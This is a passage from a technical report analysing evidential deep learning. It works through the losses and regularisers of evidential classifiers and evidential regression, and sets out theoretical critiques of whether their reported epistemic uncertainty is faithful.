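Proposition 3 concerns the wrong classes. It states that the error term falls when the network removes evidence from the wrong class with the largest parameter. Sensoy and colleagues want a network to "avoid generating evidences at all for observations it cannot explain", and they present the proposition as a guarantee of this behaviour, which they call "learned loss attenuation", citing Kendall and Gal. For a wrong class $l$, the derivative is

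$$\frac{\partial L^{\text{err}}}{\partial \alpha_l} = \frac{2}{S}\left(\hat p_l + \hat p_j - \sum_k \hat p_k^2\right)$$

A positive derivative means that removing evidence lowers the error. The derivative is always positive when $l$ is the wrong class with the highest probability. No wrong class has a probability above $\hat p_l$, and the wrong classes' probabilities sum to less than one, so their squares sum to less than $\hat p_l$. The correct class adds $\hat p_j^2$, which is less than $\hat p_j$. The full sum of squares is therefore less than $\hat p_l + \hat p_j$.

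The argument fails for a smaller wrong class. Take three classes with parameters (1, 18, 1), where the first class is correct. The mean probabilities are 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, and their squares sum to 0.815. For the second class the bracket is 0.95 − 0.815, which is positive. For the third it is 0.10 − 0.815, which is negative, so the network lowers its error by adding evidence for the third class even though that class is also wrong. The extra evidence takes probability away from the dominant wrong class. The error starts at 1.715, and three possible changes of one unit compare as follows:

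| Change | Parameters | Error term |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one unit from the dominant wrong class | (1, 17, 1) | 1.701 |
| Add one unit to the other wrong class | (1, 18, 2) | 1.651 |
| Add one unit to the correct class | (2, 18, 1) | 1.556 |

Removing evidence helps least of the three. The proposition is true, but it shows only that one particular reduction in evidence lowers the error, not that total evidence will fall on an example the network cannot explain.

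The proposition also leaves out the variance term, which rises as the network withdraws evidence. In the two-class example, it rises from 0.016 to 0.167, while the error term falls by 1.12. For the largest wrong class, the error term always falls by more than the variance term rises. The derivative of the full loss is more complicated, but it is also positive whenever all the parameters are at least 1.

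### The regulariser

Sensoy and colleagues recognised that the loss might leave misleading evidence in place. In their example, a network learns to associate a large circular stroke with the digit zero, but some sixes have the same stroke. If there are only a few such sixes, reducing the evidence that the stroke produces would lower the loss on them but raise it by more on the many zeros. The network may therefore keep producing evidence for zero on those sixes. This does little harm if the evidence for six is greater. But when the network cannot classify an image correctly, Sensoy and colleagues want its total evidence to shrink to zero.

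They add a regulariser to achieve this:

$$\lambda_t\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\,\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\ \big\|\ \mathrm{Dir}(1, \dots, 1)\,\big], \qquad \lambda_t = \min\left(1, \tfrac{t}{10}\right)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. Here it measures the distance to the uniform Dirichlet distribution, which represents no evidence. The parameters $\tilde\alpha$ are the network's own, except that the parameter of the correct class is set to 1, so the penalty counts only evidence for the wrong classes.

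With two classes and $e$ units of evidence for the wrong one, the divergence is $\ln(1+e) - e/(1+e)$. Evidence of (0, 8) therefore adds 1.31 at full weight and raises the total from 1.64 to 2.94, while (0, 0) and (8, 0) add nothing. The regulariser also makes the loss fall faster as wrong evidence is removed. At eight units of wrong evidence, the loss falls at a rate of about 0.033 per unit without it, and the regulariser at full weight adds another 0.099.

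The weight $\lambda_t$ depends on the training epoch $t$, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. It starts at 0.1 in epoch 1 and rises by 0.1 per epoch until it reaches 1 in epoch 10, where it stays. Early in training, the network misclassifies many examples that it could learn to classify later. A full penalty could drive their evidence to zero before the network had found useful features, so Sensoy and colleagues introduce the penalty gradually to avoid this "premature convergence". In 1994, Nix and Weigend handled the same problem by delaying the uncertainty output until the network had learned to predict.

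Part of the evidential classifier's tendency to report ignorance comes from design choices rather than from the data, because designers choose the regulariser's target, its weight and the ten-epoch schedule. Kendall and Gal, by contrast, could argue that a likelihood had fixed the weight of their log term.

Liu and colleagues give a reason to include a penalty on evidence in the objective. They train the network's Dirichlet distribution to match the result of a generalised Bayesian update, which gives an expected log loss plus a divergence from the prior with weight $1/\tau$. Replacing the log loss with squared error gives an objective close to that of Sensoy and colleagues, except that the divergence applies to all evidence, while the 2018 regulariser exempts evidence for the correct class. More importantly, the derivation gives no value for $\tau$, which determines how many observations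 one label is worth. Liu and colleagues also accept that the resulting uncertainty does not fall to zero as the amount of data grows without limit, which is hard to reconcile with calling it epistemic in the usual sense.

### The tests of 2018

Sensoy and colleagues tested the classifier with LeNet, a small image network. They first trained it on handwritten digits from MNIST and ran it on images of letters from notMNIST. No digit label is correct for a letter, so a good network should be as uncertain as possible. They then trained a larger version on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) and ran it on images from the other five. They compared the classifier with methods including an ordinary softmax network, dropout, a deep ensemble and several Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution over their weights.

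On both tests, the evidential network's predictions were much closer to maximum uncertainty than the other methods' predictions. It lost little accuracy on familiar images, scoring 99.3% on MNIST, against 99.4% for the softmax network, and 83% on the five CIFAR-10 classes, against 76% for softmax, 79% for the ensemble and 84% for dropout. When Sensoy and colleagues rejected predictions whose vacuity exceeded a threshold, accuracy on the rest rose as they lowered the threshold and eventually reached 100%.

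They also rotated an image of the digit 1. The softmax network classified it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, both with high probability. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. On images altered to cause mistakes, dropout kept the highest accuracy on MNIST but remained confident when it was wrong, while the evidential network was less accurate and much more uncertain about its errors.

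These were striking results for a method that needs only one pass. But when comparing methods, Sensoy and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the mean class probabilities, because the other methods have no vacuity. Entropy depends only on those probabilities, so it is the same whether the network has no evidence or a large amount of evenly split evidence, two cases the method is meant to tell apart. The tests therefore showed that the network spread its probabilities widely on letters and unfamiliar objects, but not that it did so because it had little evidence.

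Later results have been less favourable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* reports that later studies found the original method less confident on hard examples near class boundaries but still confident on out-of-distribution inputs. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still lists the single pass as an advantage, but identifies three weaknesses: sensitivity to the choice of regulariser, difficulty in calibrating the scale of the evidence, and overconfidence on inputs far from the training data. It attributes the overconfidence to the Dirichlet model itself, which has no mechanism for recognising such inputs.

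The benchmark in *probly* used a standard 50-layer network, three training runs per method, and ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs than those used in 2018. When each method rejected its most uncertain predictions, evidential models did consistently worse than a single ordinary network. They were also among the worst at separating ImageNet photographs from other datasets' images of textures, plants and animals. The advantage seen in 2018 evidently did not carry over to this setting.

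### Evidence for a predicted quantity

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, extended the idea from class labels to quantities such as distances. Their network treats both the mean and the variance of each target as unknown and outputs a distribution over their possible values, which takes four numbers:

- $\gamma$, the prediction;
- $\nu$, the number of virtual observations that support the prediction;
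- $\alpha$, which acts as the corresponding count for the variance;
- $\beta$, which together with $\alpha$ sets the size of the variance.

In formal terms, the target's variance $\sigma^2$ follows an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and its mean $\mu$ follows a normal distribution around $\gamma$ with variance $\sigma^2/\nu$. The two kinds of uncertainty are then

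$$\text{aleatoric} = \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = \frac{\beta}{\alpha - 1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \mathrm{Var}[\mu] = \frac{\beta}{(\alpha - 1)\,\nu}$$

Dividing by $\nu$ follows the rule for the variance of an average. If bus journey times have a variance of 9, the average of nine journeys has a variance of 1. Similarly, a network that outputs $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 9$ and $\nu = 9$ reports an aleatoric variance of 9 and an epistemic variance of 1. With $\nu = 1$, both are 9.

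Averaging over the unknown mean and variance turns the predicted distribution into a Student-t distribution, which resembles the normal but has heavier tails. The main part of the loss is its negative log likelihood. For a residual $r = y - \gamma$ and with $\Omega = 2\beta(1+\nu)$, it is

$$L^{\text{NLL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\pi}{\nu} - \alpha \ln \Omega + \left(\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\ln\left(\nu r^2 + \Omega\right) + \ln\frac{\Gamma(\alpha)}{\Gamma(\alpha + \frac{1}{2})}$$

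where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers.

Amini and colleagues wanted a regulariser like the one for classifiers, but the divergence from a state of no evidence is undefined for this distribution. Measuring it from a state of very little evidence made the results too sensitive to how little they chose. They instead penalise evidence in proportion to the error:

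$$L = L^{\text{NLL}} + \lambda\,|r|\,(2\nu + \alpha)$$

For a journey with a residual of 3, outputs of $\nu = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$ give a penalty of 12 before weighting, and raising $\nu$ to 9 increases the penalty to 60. If the prediction is exact, the penalty is zero no matter how much evidence the network reports.

Speed was the clearest benefit. On nine standard regression datasets, the evidential network took about 1 millisecond per prediction, while dropout and ensembles, each using five samples, took 3 to 4. Its likelihood scores were the best or statistically tied with the best on all nine. Dropout often had the smaller prediction error, for example 1.66 against 2.06 on a dataset about energy use. Amini and colleagues also trained the network to estimate depth from over 27,000 indoor images. On test images its confidence levels were off by 0.033 on average, compared with 0.048 for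 the ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. Its uncertainty rose on outdoor driving scenes, which were not in the training data, about as clearly as it did for dropout and the ensemble.

A simpler experiment shows how strongly epistemic uncertainty depends on the penalty. Amini and colleagues trained networks on noisy points from the curve $y = x^3$ with $x$ between −4 and 4, and tested them up to ±6. With the penalty's weight $\lambda$ set to 0.01, epistemic uncertainty grew outside the training range, as it should. As they reduced $\lambda$, it decayed towards zero there. The penalty applies only to training points, so the loss does not directly constrain the network's outputs outside that range, and the network extrapolates. In a reply to reviewers, Amini and colleagues agreed that the method gives "no guarantees" of high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data, and cited their experiments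 as support for it.

The reviewers also asked whether the penalty makes noise look like ignorance. Noisy targets leave large residuals even where training data are plentiful, and the penalty lowers the evidence where residuals are large. Amini and colleagues responded with a one-dimensional test in which the penalty used the residual divided by the predicted spread. The estimates of noise and ignorance separated in a noisy region within the training range, but their other experiments used the plain residual.

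There is a further difficulty in the loss itself. A Student-t distribution has three parameters and the network has four outputs. Apart from $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, the likelihood depends only on the combination $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$. Keep $\alpha$ at 2 and compare two sets of outputs:

| $\nu$ | $\beta$ | $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$ | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | 16 | 18 | 16 | 2 |

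Both give the same likelihood for every possible target. The data can determine the total of 18, but not how much of it is noise and how much is ignorance. That split depends on the penalty, which is lower for a smaller $\nu$ whenever the residual is non-zero. If the network lowers $\nu$ towards zero and adjusts $\beta$ to keep the total at 18, the aleatoric part shrinks towards zero and the epistemic part approaches 18.

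In practice, training usually stops short of this extreme. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (2022) found that $\nu$ drops quickly during training and levels off after a few epochs. It explains that $\nu$ is tied to $\alpha$ and $\beta$ through the width of the Student-t distribution, which delays the effect of the penalty. By the time the network could reduce the evidence without changing the width, the residuals are small and the penalty has little effect. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) draws on this analysis to describe the method's success as probably an artefact of optimisation. The experiments of Amini and colleagues may still show a useful signal, but the objective does not explain why the epistemic output takes the value it does.

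### Two forms of attenuation

A Gaussian network can lower its loss without changing its prediction, by raising the variance to reduce the weight of the residual. When an evidential classifier removes its evidence for the wrong class, going from (0, 8) to (0, 0), its prediction changes. The mean probability of the correct class rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the loss falls because the new prediction is less wrong.

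Holding the mean fixed makes the difference plain. The evidential loss can be written as

$$L = \sum_k (y_k - \hat p_k)^2 + \frac{1 - \sum_k \hat p_k^2}{S + 1}$$

If the mean is fixed, lowering the concentration $S$ can only raise the loss. The error isn't multiplied by a factor that shrinks as uncertainty grows, so this loss doesn't meet Young and colleagues' formal definition of learnable attenuation. The evidential network attenuates in a looser sense, in that it can lower an example's loss by reporting less evidence, but only if doing so moves the mean towards the label.

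An ordinary softmax classifier trained on squared error can do this as well. Moving its probability for the correct class from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers its loss from 1.62 to 0.50, the same fall as in the evidential error term. Proposition 3 is thus about mean class probabilities and would hold without any notion of evidence. The Dirichlet design adds a link between the mean and the amount of evidence. With zero evidence, every Dirichlet parameter equals 1, so the mean has to be uniform. But a uniform mean doesn't imply zero evidence, since a network can report one with any amount of evidence.

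Withholding evidence also affects further learning differently from raising the variance. In a Gaussian network, a higher variance weakens the example's influence on the prediction. In the two-class evidential example, adding evidence to the correct class lowers the loss at a rate of 0.31 per unit when the evidence is (0, 8) and 0.56 when it is (0, 0). By this measure, an example without evidence pulls the network more strongly towards the right answer, provided that the last layer passes the gradient on. The last-layer function in the 2018 network does not pass it on once its output is stuck at zero.

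Attenuation is also less necessary for a classifier. The squared error between a label and a set of probabilities cannot exceed 2, so no single mislabelled image can dominate the average loss as a large residual can in regression.

Deep evidential regression is closer to the Gaussian form. It divides the residual by a predicted width, and its heavy-tailed Student-t likelihood gives it a second kind of protection against large residuals. With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 9$ and $\nu = 1$, a residual of 3 exerts a pull of 0.33 on the prediction through the likelihood, the same as in a Gaussian network with a variance of 9. For a residual of 30, the Gaussian pull grows to 3.3 while the Student-t pull drops to 0.16, and for a residual of 300 they are 33 and 0.017. Unlike the Gaussian loss, the Student-t loss can therefore discount a five-hour bus delay even if nothing in the input predicted it.

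## The critics' view: the loss does not determine how much evidence to report

On the evidential reading, a network's outputs act as counts of observations, so an input supported by more training examples should receive more evidence. The following calculation, which is original to this report, checks this in a small case using the loss of Sensoy and colleagues.

### An input with evenly split labels

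Suppose there are two classes, one input appears many times in the training data, half the time with each label, and the network gives both classes the same evidence. The mean probability of each class is then 0.5, so the error term is 0.5 whichever label an example has, and the variance term is $0.5/(S+1)$. Their sum, the loss, falls from 0.667 with no evidence ($S = 2$) to 0.524 at $S = 20$, and approaches 0.5 as $S$ grows further. Without the regulariser, the network therefore lowers its loss by reporting more evidence about an input whose label it cannot predict.

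After a million examples, an observer would be sure that the odds are even and could fairly claim a lot of evidence. But training averages the loss over examples, so the number of examples does not appear in the formula. Reporting extra evidence lowers the loss by the same amount after two examples as after two million.

The regulariser puts a price on evidence. Whichever label an example carries, the penalty applies to the evidence for the other class. If both Dirichlet parameters equal $b$ and the penalty has weight $\lambda$, the average loss is

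$$L(b) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2(2b+1)} + \lambda\left(\ln b - 1 + \frac{1}{b}\right)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $4b - 3/b - 1/b^2 = 1/\lambda$. The vacuity is $2/S = 1/b$.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Best parameter $b$ | Evidence for each class | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 2.80 | 1.80 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 25.03 | 24.03 | 0.04 |

These values hold for any number of examples. An observer who counted the examples would report a vacuity of 0.5 after one of each class and about 0.000001 after a million of each. The network's best vacuity depends on $\lambda$. Under the 2018 schedule, the best vacuity for this input rises from 0.36 in the first epoch to 0.89 in the tenth, even though the data do not change.

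If the labels always agree, the best vacuity is zero. The regulariser does not penalise evidence for the correct class. With no evidence for the wrong class and a parameter of $a$ for the correct one, the loss is $4/((a+1)(a+2))$, which keeps falling as $a$ grows. The same holds for an input that appears only once, because there is no second label to conflict with the first. Between these extremes, labels that split nine to one give a best vacuity of about 0.31 at full weight.

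At the optimum of this example, vacuity measures aleatoric uncertainty, in the form of disagreement among the labels, on a scale that the designer sets through $\lambda$. A single observation of an unfamiliar kind gets a vacuity of 0, and a million tosses of a fair coin get 0.89. Counting observations would instead give the single observation the higher vacuity.

### Two requirements for an honest loss

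Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) asked the question more generally. A classifier can learn class probabilities because labels are samples from those probabilities. To learn a distribution over probabilities in the same way, it would need samples of probabilities, and no dataset contains them. They therefore asked whether some loss on ordinary labels could still make a learner report its epistemic uncertainty faithfully, and set two minimal requirements:

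1. As the sample grows, the expected uncertainty of the loss-minimising report should never rise, and at some point it should fall.
2. With unlimited data, the report should converge to a point mass on the true probabilities. A point mass is a distribution that puts all its weight on one value, so it expresses complete certainty.

They worked with repeated tosses of one coin, so the learner did not have to generalise between inputs, and they let it report any second-order distribution, not only a Dirichlet.

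Their first theorem covers losses without a regulariser, which average an ordinary loss, such as squared error or log loss, over the reported distribution. Squared error and log loss are both convex, so the loss of the average prediction is never greater than the average loss of the predictions. Replacing a spread-out distribution with a point mass at its mean therefore never increases the loss. A point mass minimises the loss at every sample size, so the reported uncertainty starts at zero and cannot fall with more data. After a single toss that lands heads, the learner minimises the loss by reporting complete certainty that the coin always lands heads.

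Two more theorems cover a loss with an added penalty on the divergence from the uniform distribution. If the penalty's weight is too large, the report does not converge to a point mass, which violates the second requirement. If the weight is too small, the report is a point mass from the start, which violates the first. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that their two bounds may leave a range of weights to which neither theorem applies, though they argue that sharper bounds could narrow it.

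For squared error, the general formula for the minimiser in their paper gives a full solution. If a coin has landed heads in a fraction $f$ of its tosses, the best report is a normal distribution centred on $f$, cut off at 0 and 1, whose variance before the cut is $\lambda/4$. Its width depends on the weight $\lambda$ but not on the number of tosses. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the standard deviation is 0.05, which is also the standard error of the observed frequency after 100 tosses of a fair coin. The learner would be too confident after 10 tosses, about right after 100, and far too cautious after a million. There is no gap to exploit with this loss, because every positive weight gives the report some width.

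This penalty covers evidence for all classes, while the 2018 regulariser exempts the correct one. Bengs and colleagues treat the two as essentially the same, but because of this difference their theorems on regularised losses do not strictly apply to the original evidential classifier. The opening example does cover that classifier, at least for Dirichlet outputs with equal evidence on an evenly split input. The loss is lowest at a vacuity of 0 after one toss of a fair coin, and at 0.89 after a very large number of tosses with the regulariser at full weight. The uncertainty rises with more data and does not approach zero, which violates both requirements.

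The theorems are more persuasive than the accompanying simulation, which shows that the penalty's weight strongly affects the reported uncertainty but doesn't show that uncertainty fails to fall with more data. The simulation measures uncertainty by an entropy that is 0 for a point mass and 9.97 for the uniform distribution. For a fair coin and a weight of 1, the average entropy falls from 9.6 after 10 tosses to 3.2 after 100,000, although the paper argues that the prior's influence should not diminish with sample size. The simulation may have applied the penalty once for the whole dataset, like a Bayesian prior, rather than to every example, as the paper describes. That would explain why a weight of 0.1 with 1,000 tosses, a weight of 1 with 10,000 and a weight of 10 with 100,000 all give an entropy of about 4.9.

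Bengs and colleagues also point out that a flat report need not express ignorance. A learner that knows a coin is fair gains little from concentrating its report around one-half, and doing so increases its penalty. It may then report a flat distribution, which they would read as "knowing the prediction does not matter". Similarly, high vacuity on an ambiguous photograph could mean that the network lacks evidence or that it knows the photograph is ambiguous.

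### No loss on single labels singles out the honest report

Their 2022 results concern previously proposed losses, so a better one might have existed. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) tried to rule this out with the theory of scoring rules. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss only by reporting its actual belief. Squared error is strictly proper for ordinary probabilities. If a forecaster believes the chance of heads is 0.7, its expected loss over the two classes is 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.50 for reporting 0.5 or 0.9.

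They extended the definition to second-order beliefs. The learner now holds a distribution over possible probabilities and reports a distribution of the same kind, and the loss compares that report with one observed label. The learner's expected loss averages first over the probabilities in the distribution it holds and then over the labels drawn under each one.

No such loss can be strictly proper. Suppose one learner is certain that a coin is fair and another considers every probability of heads equally likely. Both expect heads with probability 0.5 on the next toss, because the chance of a single label depends only on the mean of a belief. The loss is computed from one label at a time, so both learners expect the same loss for any given report. If reporting certainty were the unique best choice for the first learner, it would also be the unique best choice for the second, even though the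 second is uncertain.

Two tosses of the same coin would distinguish the beliefs. The tosses match with probability 1/2 if the coin is fair and 2/3 if every probability of heads is equally likely. But these losses score each label separately, and most datasets give each input only one label.

In its formal theorems, the January 2023 preprint makes the stronger claim that, under certain conditions, no loss can even be proper. A loss is proper if the honest report is among the best reports, even if others tie with it. For classification, the first condition is too weak to rule out a proper loss. With two classes, the squared error of the mean probability satisfies this condition and is proper, since a learner that reports its true belief also reports the right mean. It isn't strictly proper, because any other distribution with the same mean does equally well. In its conclusion, the paper claims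 only that there seems to be no strictly proper loss of this kind, and the argument from the mean supports that claim for both classification and regression.

Bengs and colleagues infer that learning about epistemic uncertainty must be Bayesian and start from a prior, which then influences how much uncertainty the learner reports. The theorem applies to a single network that learns its second-order output by minimising a loss on labels. It does not cover methods that get their uncertainty elsewhere, such as from the disagreement within an ensemble.

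### Inner and outer losses

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, sorted evidential deep learning losses by whether they average over the reported distribution before or after computing the loss. An outer loss computes the loss for each possible set of probabilities and then averages, as the squared error of Sensoy and colleagues does. An inner loss averages the probabilities first and then computes one loss. The two kinds fail differently without a regulariser.

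For outer losses, Jürgens and colleagues extend the point-mass result from a coin to networks with inputs. If the network is flexible enough to approximate any function and the ordinary loss is convex, one of the minimisers reports a point mass at every training input. The result covers classification, regression and count data.

An inner loss does not determine the amount of evidence. In classification, it depends only on the mean class probabilities, so evidence of (1, 1) and evidence of (1,000, 1,000) give the same loss on every label. If a regulariser is added, the data determine the mean, and the penalty determines which of the equally well-fitting amounts of evidence the network reports.

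Deep evidential regression, from Amini and colleagues, also uses an inner loss, and its likelihood fixes only the total of the two variances. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* shows that, unless the residual is exactly zero, the full loss favours setting $\nu$, the number of virtual observations, to zero regardless of the data. This holds for every positive weight on the penalty, so tuning that weight, which Amini and colleagues named as a main limitation, cannot supply the missing constraint.

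The effect on the estimates was large. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* repeats the experiment on the curve $y = x^3$ with 50 networks and 1,000 points, whose noise has a standard deviation of 3 everywhere. The networks' estimate of the noise varied along the curve and peaked at roughly 0.7, but the width of the fitted Student-t distribution came out close to 3. With that width and an $\alpha$ of about 2, the two variances must add up to about 18. The noise accounts for only about 0.5 of this (0.7 squared), so the remaining variance, more than 17, is attributed to ignorance, even though the region has plenty of training points. The paper proposes using the width as the estimate of noise and $1/\sqrt{\nu}$ as a relative indicator of ignorance. With these measures, most of the characteristic shape that had seemed epistemic moved into the noise estimate.

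In a Gaussian network, by contrast, a single variance minimises the loss for a given residual. That variance can reflect misfit as well as noise, as it did with Nix and Weigend's laser data.

### A standard for the right amount of uncertainty

Jürgens and colleagues propose a reference distribution for judging whether a network reports its uncertainty faithfully. It is the distribution of predictions one would get by drawing many training sets of the same size from the same source, training an ordinary network on each, and recording the probabilities each network predicts for one input. The spread of these predictions shows how much the answer depends on which examples were in the training set. They argue that an evidential network should report approximately this distribution.

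For a coin, the ordinary prediction is the observed frequency of heads. If the coin is fair, the reference has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ tosses, which is 0.05 for 100 tosses and 0.005 for 10,000. The regularised squared-error loss above, with $\lambda = 0.01$, gives 0.05 in both cases. For large enough samples, a designer could match the reference by choosing $\lambda = 1/N$, but then $\lambda$ has to change with the sample size, and in a real dataset some inputs have many similar examples and others have few.

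Their theorem on regularised losses is weaker than this example may suggest. It states that for any source of data there are some weight $\lambda$ and some input for which the report differs from the reference. A well-chosen weight might still bring the two close everywhere. The proof is more informative. In it, Jürgens and colleagues rewrite the penalty as a constraint on the total epistemic uncertainty across the training inputs, which they call an "uncertainty budget". The weight fixes the size of the budget, and training can only distribute it.

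One can also question the reference as a standard, because it depends on the network's design and the training algorithm. Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge this and do not present it as the true epistemic uncertainty. The reference also captures only the variation between training sets, so if every network makes the same mistake on an unfamiliar input, it is narrow and does not reveal the mistake. But a defender of evidential networks who rejects the reference needs another standard, and the results on coin tosses do not depend on the reference.

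### The regulariser as a prior

Defenders can reply that the regulariser is a prior, which every Bayesian method needs, and that its weight is no more arbitrary than any other prior belief. The most developed form of this reply is the generalised Bayesian update of Liu and colleagues, in which each label adds $\tau$ to a Dirichlet parameter and the regulariser has weight $1/\tau$.

Ordinary Bayesian inference counts the prior once, so the prior's influence shrinks as data accumulate. Two people who start with quite different priors about a coin will agree after enough tosses. The evidential objective counts the prior again with every example, so the prior's influence grows as fast as the data's. Bengs and colleagues made this objection in 2022.

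Solving the objective of Liu and colleagues for a flexible network shows how much this matters. Suppose that an input has label $k$ in a fraction $f_k$ of its examples. With the uniform prior, the best Dirichlet parameters are

$$\alpha_k = 1 + \tau f_k$$

The fractions add up to one, so the total evidence at the optimum is $\tau$ for every training input. With a fixed $\tau$, every training input would therefore have the same vacuity. With two classes and $\tau = 10$, that vacuity is 2/12, or about 0.17, whether the input appeared once or a thousand times and whether or not its labels agreed.

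Bengs and colleagues mention the option of reducing the penalty's weight as the dataset grows. This would fix the coin example, since a weight of $1/N$ makes $\tau$ equal to $N$, so the evidence equals the number of tosses. In a dataset with many different inputs, however, $N$ counts all the examples, and every input would get evidence of $N$. A photograph of a rare bird would get as much evidence as a photograph of a common one. The relevant count is the number of examples similar to the input, which does not appear in the loss on a single label.

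The method Liu and colleagues finally propose lowers $\tau$ during training in inverse proportion to a running sum of the network's own concentrations, multiplied by a constant that the designer chooses. It also makes the prior's strength depend on the evidence. The amount of evidence then depends on the schedule for $\tau$ as well as on the data.

Liu and colleagues suggest a different name for evidential uncertainty because it does not vanish with unlimited data. A full Bayesian treatment has three sources of uncertainty: the random label, the unknown class probabilities for an input, and the unknown weights of the network. An evidential network uses a single set of weights, which removes the third source. They therefore call what remains "distributional" uncertainty and reserve "epistemic" for uncertainty about the weights.

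They support this with a comparison on clean and corrupted images. Vacuity rose and fell with two other measures of distributional uncertainty, while the epistemic estimate from an ensemble followed a different trend. The agreement is weak evidence, because the other two measures come from the same Dirichlet parameters, and the paper proves that both shrink roughly in proportion to $1/S$, as vacuity does. The difference from the ensemble is stronger evidence for the critics' view. The new name is more accurate, but all the theorems still hold, and adopting it means giving up the claim that Sensoy and colleagues made for vacuity in 2018.

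### Limiting the evidence

In *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the exemption for the correct class. They argue that because nothing limits the evidence for that class, the network can lower its loss by enlarging its internal features and weights, and may then assign huge amounts of evidence even to random noise. The same runaway growth occurs in the opening example, where the labels always agree.

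They derive a replacement loss through variational inference, which approximates a Bayesian posterior by optimising over a simpler family of distributions. It keeps the squared-error and variance terms of the 2018 loss and applies the divergence penalty to all classes. They also replace the last layer. The network learns one prototype vector for each class, and the evidence for a class depends on the cosine similarity between that prototype and the input's features. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so the evidence has an upper limit, but the network learns the two numbers that determine this limit.

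This removes the runaway growth. With a positive weight on the full penalty, infinite evidence gives an infinite loss, so the theorems about point masses, which assume no regulariser, no longer describe the optimum. But the best vacuity still does not depend on the number of examples. For a two-class input and a penalty weight of 0.1, a numerical solution of the new loss, ignoring the ceiling, gives a best vacuity of about 0.2 both when the labels split evenly and when they always agree.

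The derivation also assumes the step that the critics dispute. Adding the observed counts for an input to the prior would give the correct posterior, but nobody observes those counts, so the network's outputs are used instead. Tang and colleagues add a free weight on the penalty to balance accuracy against uncertainty, and their model does not determine its value. They prove a bound on the network's error on new data and show that adding 1 to the evidence, as in the 2018 design, minimises it. This supports a particular prior but does not establish how much evidence an input should receive. With a fixed weight, the method still does not meet the 2022 requirement of convergence to certainty, and the 2023 argument about single labels still applies.

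### Networks that stop before the optimum

A more practical objection is that real networks never reach these optima. The calculations optimise the outputs for each input separately, but a real network shares its weights across all inputs, and engineers stop training after a limited number of epochs, so its evidence stays finite even when the optimum is infinite. The theorems about minimisers, including those of 2022 and all those from Jürgens and colleagues, might therefore have little bearing on trained networks. The 2023 argument is less affected because it concerns which reports give a lower loss, whether or not training finds them.

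*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* explains how an unfinished optimisation can still produce useful numbers. Where the network fits the data slowly, its residuals stay large for longer, and large residuals push $\nu$ down faster. The residuals of the first few epochs largely determine the final $\nu$, so the epistemic output reflects how quickly the network converged at each point. That speed may well be related to what is hard for the network to learn, but the paper concludes that only relative changes in the output are informative, which may be enough for tasks such as detecting unfamiliar inputs.

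Something similar could happen in an evidential classifier. Return to the input whose labels always agree, and suppose that gradient descent adjusts its evidence directly, in small steps. For a large Dirichlet parameter $a$, the loss is about $4/a^2$, so each example pushes $a$ upward at a rate of about $8/a^3$. An input with $n$ examples receives $n$ such pushes in every epoch. After $t$ epochs, $a$ is roughly proportional to

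$$(n\,t)^{1/4}$$

Here the evidence does grow with the number of examples, so a network that stops early could report less vacuity on common inputs than on rare ones. The growth is slow, since doubling the evidence takes sixteen times as many examples. It also has no natural end. In a simulation by Jürgens and colleagues, the outputs trained on an outer loss without a regulariser were still growing after 15,000 epochs. The formula treats $n$ and $t$ alike, so training sixteen times as long on the same examples would also double the evidence, even though the network would have received no new data.

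## Whether attenuation can tell noisy data from data the network has not yet fitted

Training on the Gaussian loss can also stop far from the optimum. With enough data, the average loss is lowest when the network outputs the true mean and the true noise variance. Until training gets there, however, the variance output rises wherever the errors are large, whatever their cause. Examples with large errors then have less influence on the prediction, which Kendall and Gal count as a benefit. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) agree that this helps when the targets are noisy, but argue that it can stop the network from ever learning examples that are merely hard.

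### How a high variance weakens an example

As Nix and Weigend's update rules showed, an example with residual $r$ pulls the prediction towards its target with a strength of $r/\sigma^2$. Suppose the variance output has already adapted to each example's squared residual. An example with a residual of 3 then has a variance of 9 and pulls with a strength of 3/9, or 0.33, while an example with a residual of 0.1 has a variance of 0.01 and pulls with a strength of 10. The example that the network already predicts well pulls thirty times as hard, and Seitzer and colleagues describe this Gaussian case as "rich get richer". If the loss is half the squared error, the strength of the pull is the residual itself, so the badly predicted example pulls thirty times as hard as the well-predicted one.

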